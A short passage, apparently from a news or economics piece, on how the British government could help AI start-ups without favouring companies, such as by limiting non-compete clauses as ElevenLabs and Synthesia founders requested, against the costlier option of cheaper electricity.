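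The government could also help without favouring particular companies. The founders of ElevenLabs and Synthesia, two of Britain's most successful AI start-ups, asked in October for changes to employment restrictions that they say hold back growth. Non-compete clauses, for example, can stop an engineer who leaves one company from joining a rival for months. Limiting them would cost the Treasury almost nothing. Cheaper electricity would help every data centre and factory in the country, but it would cost far more.
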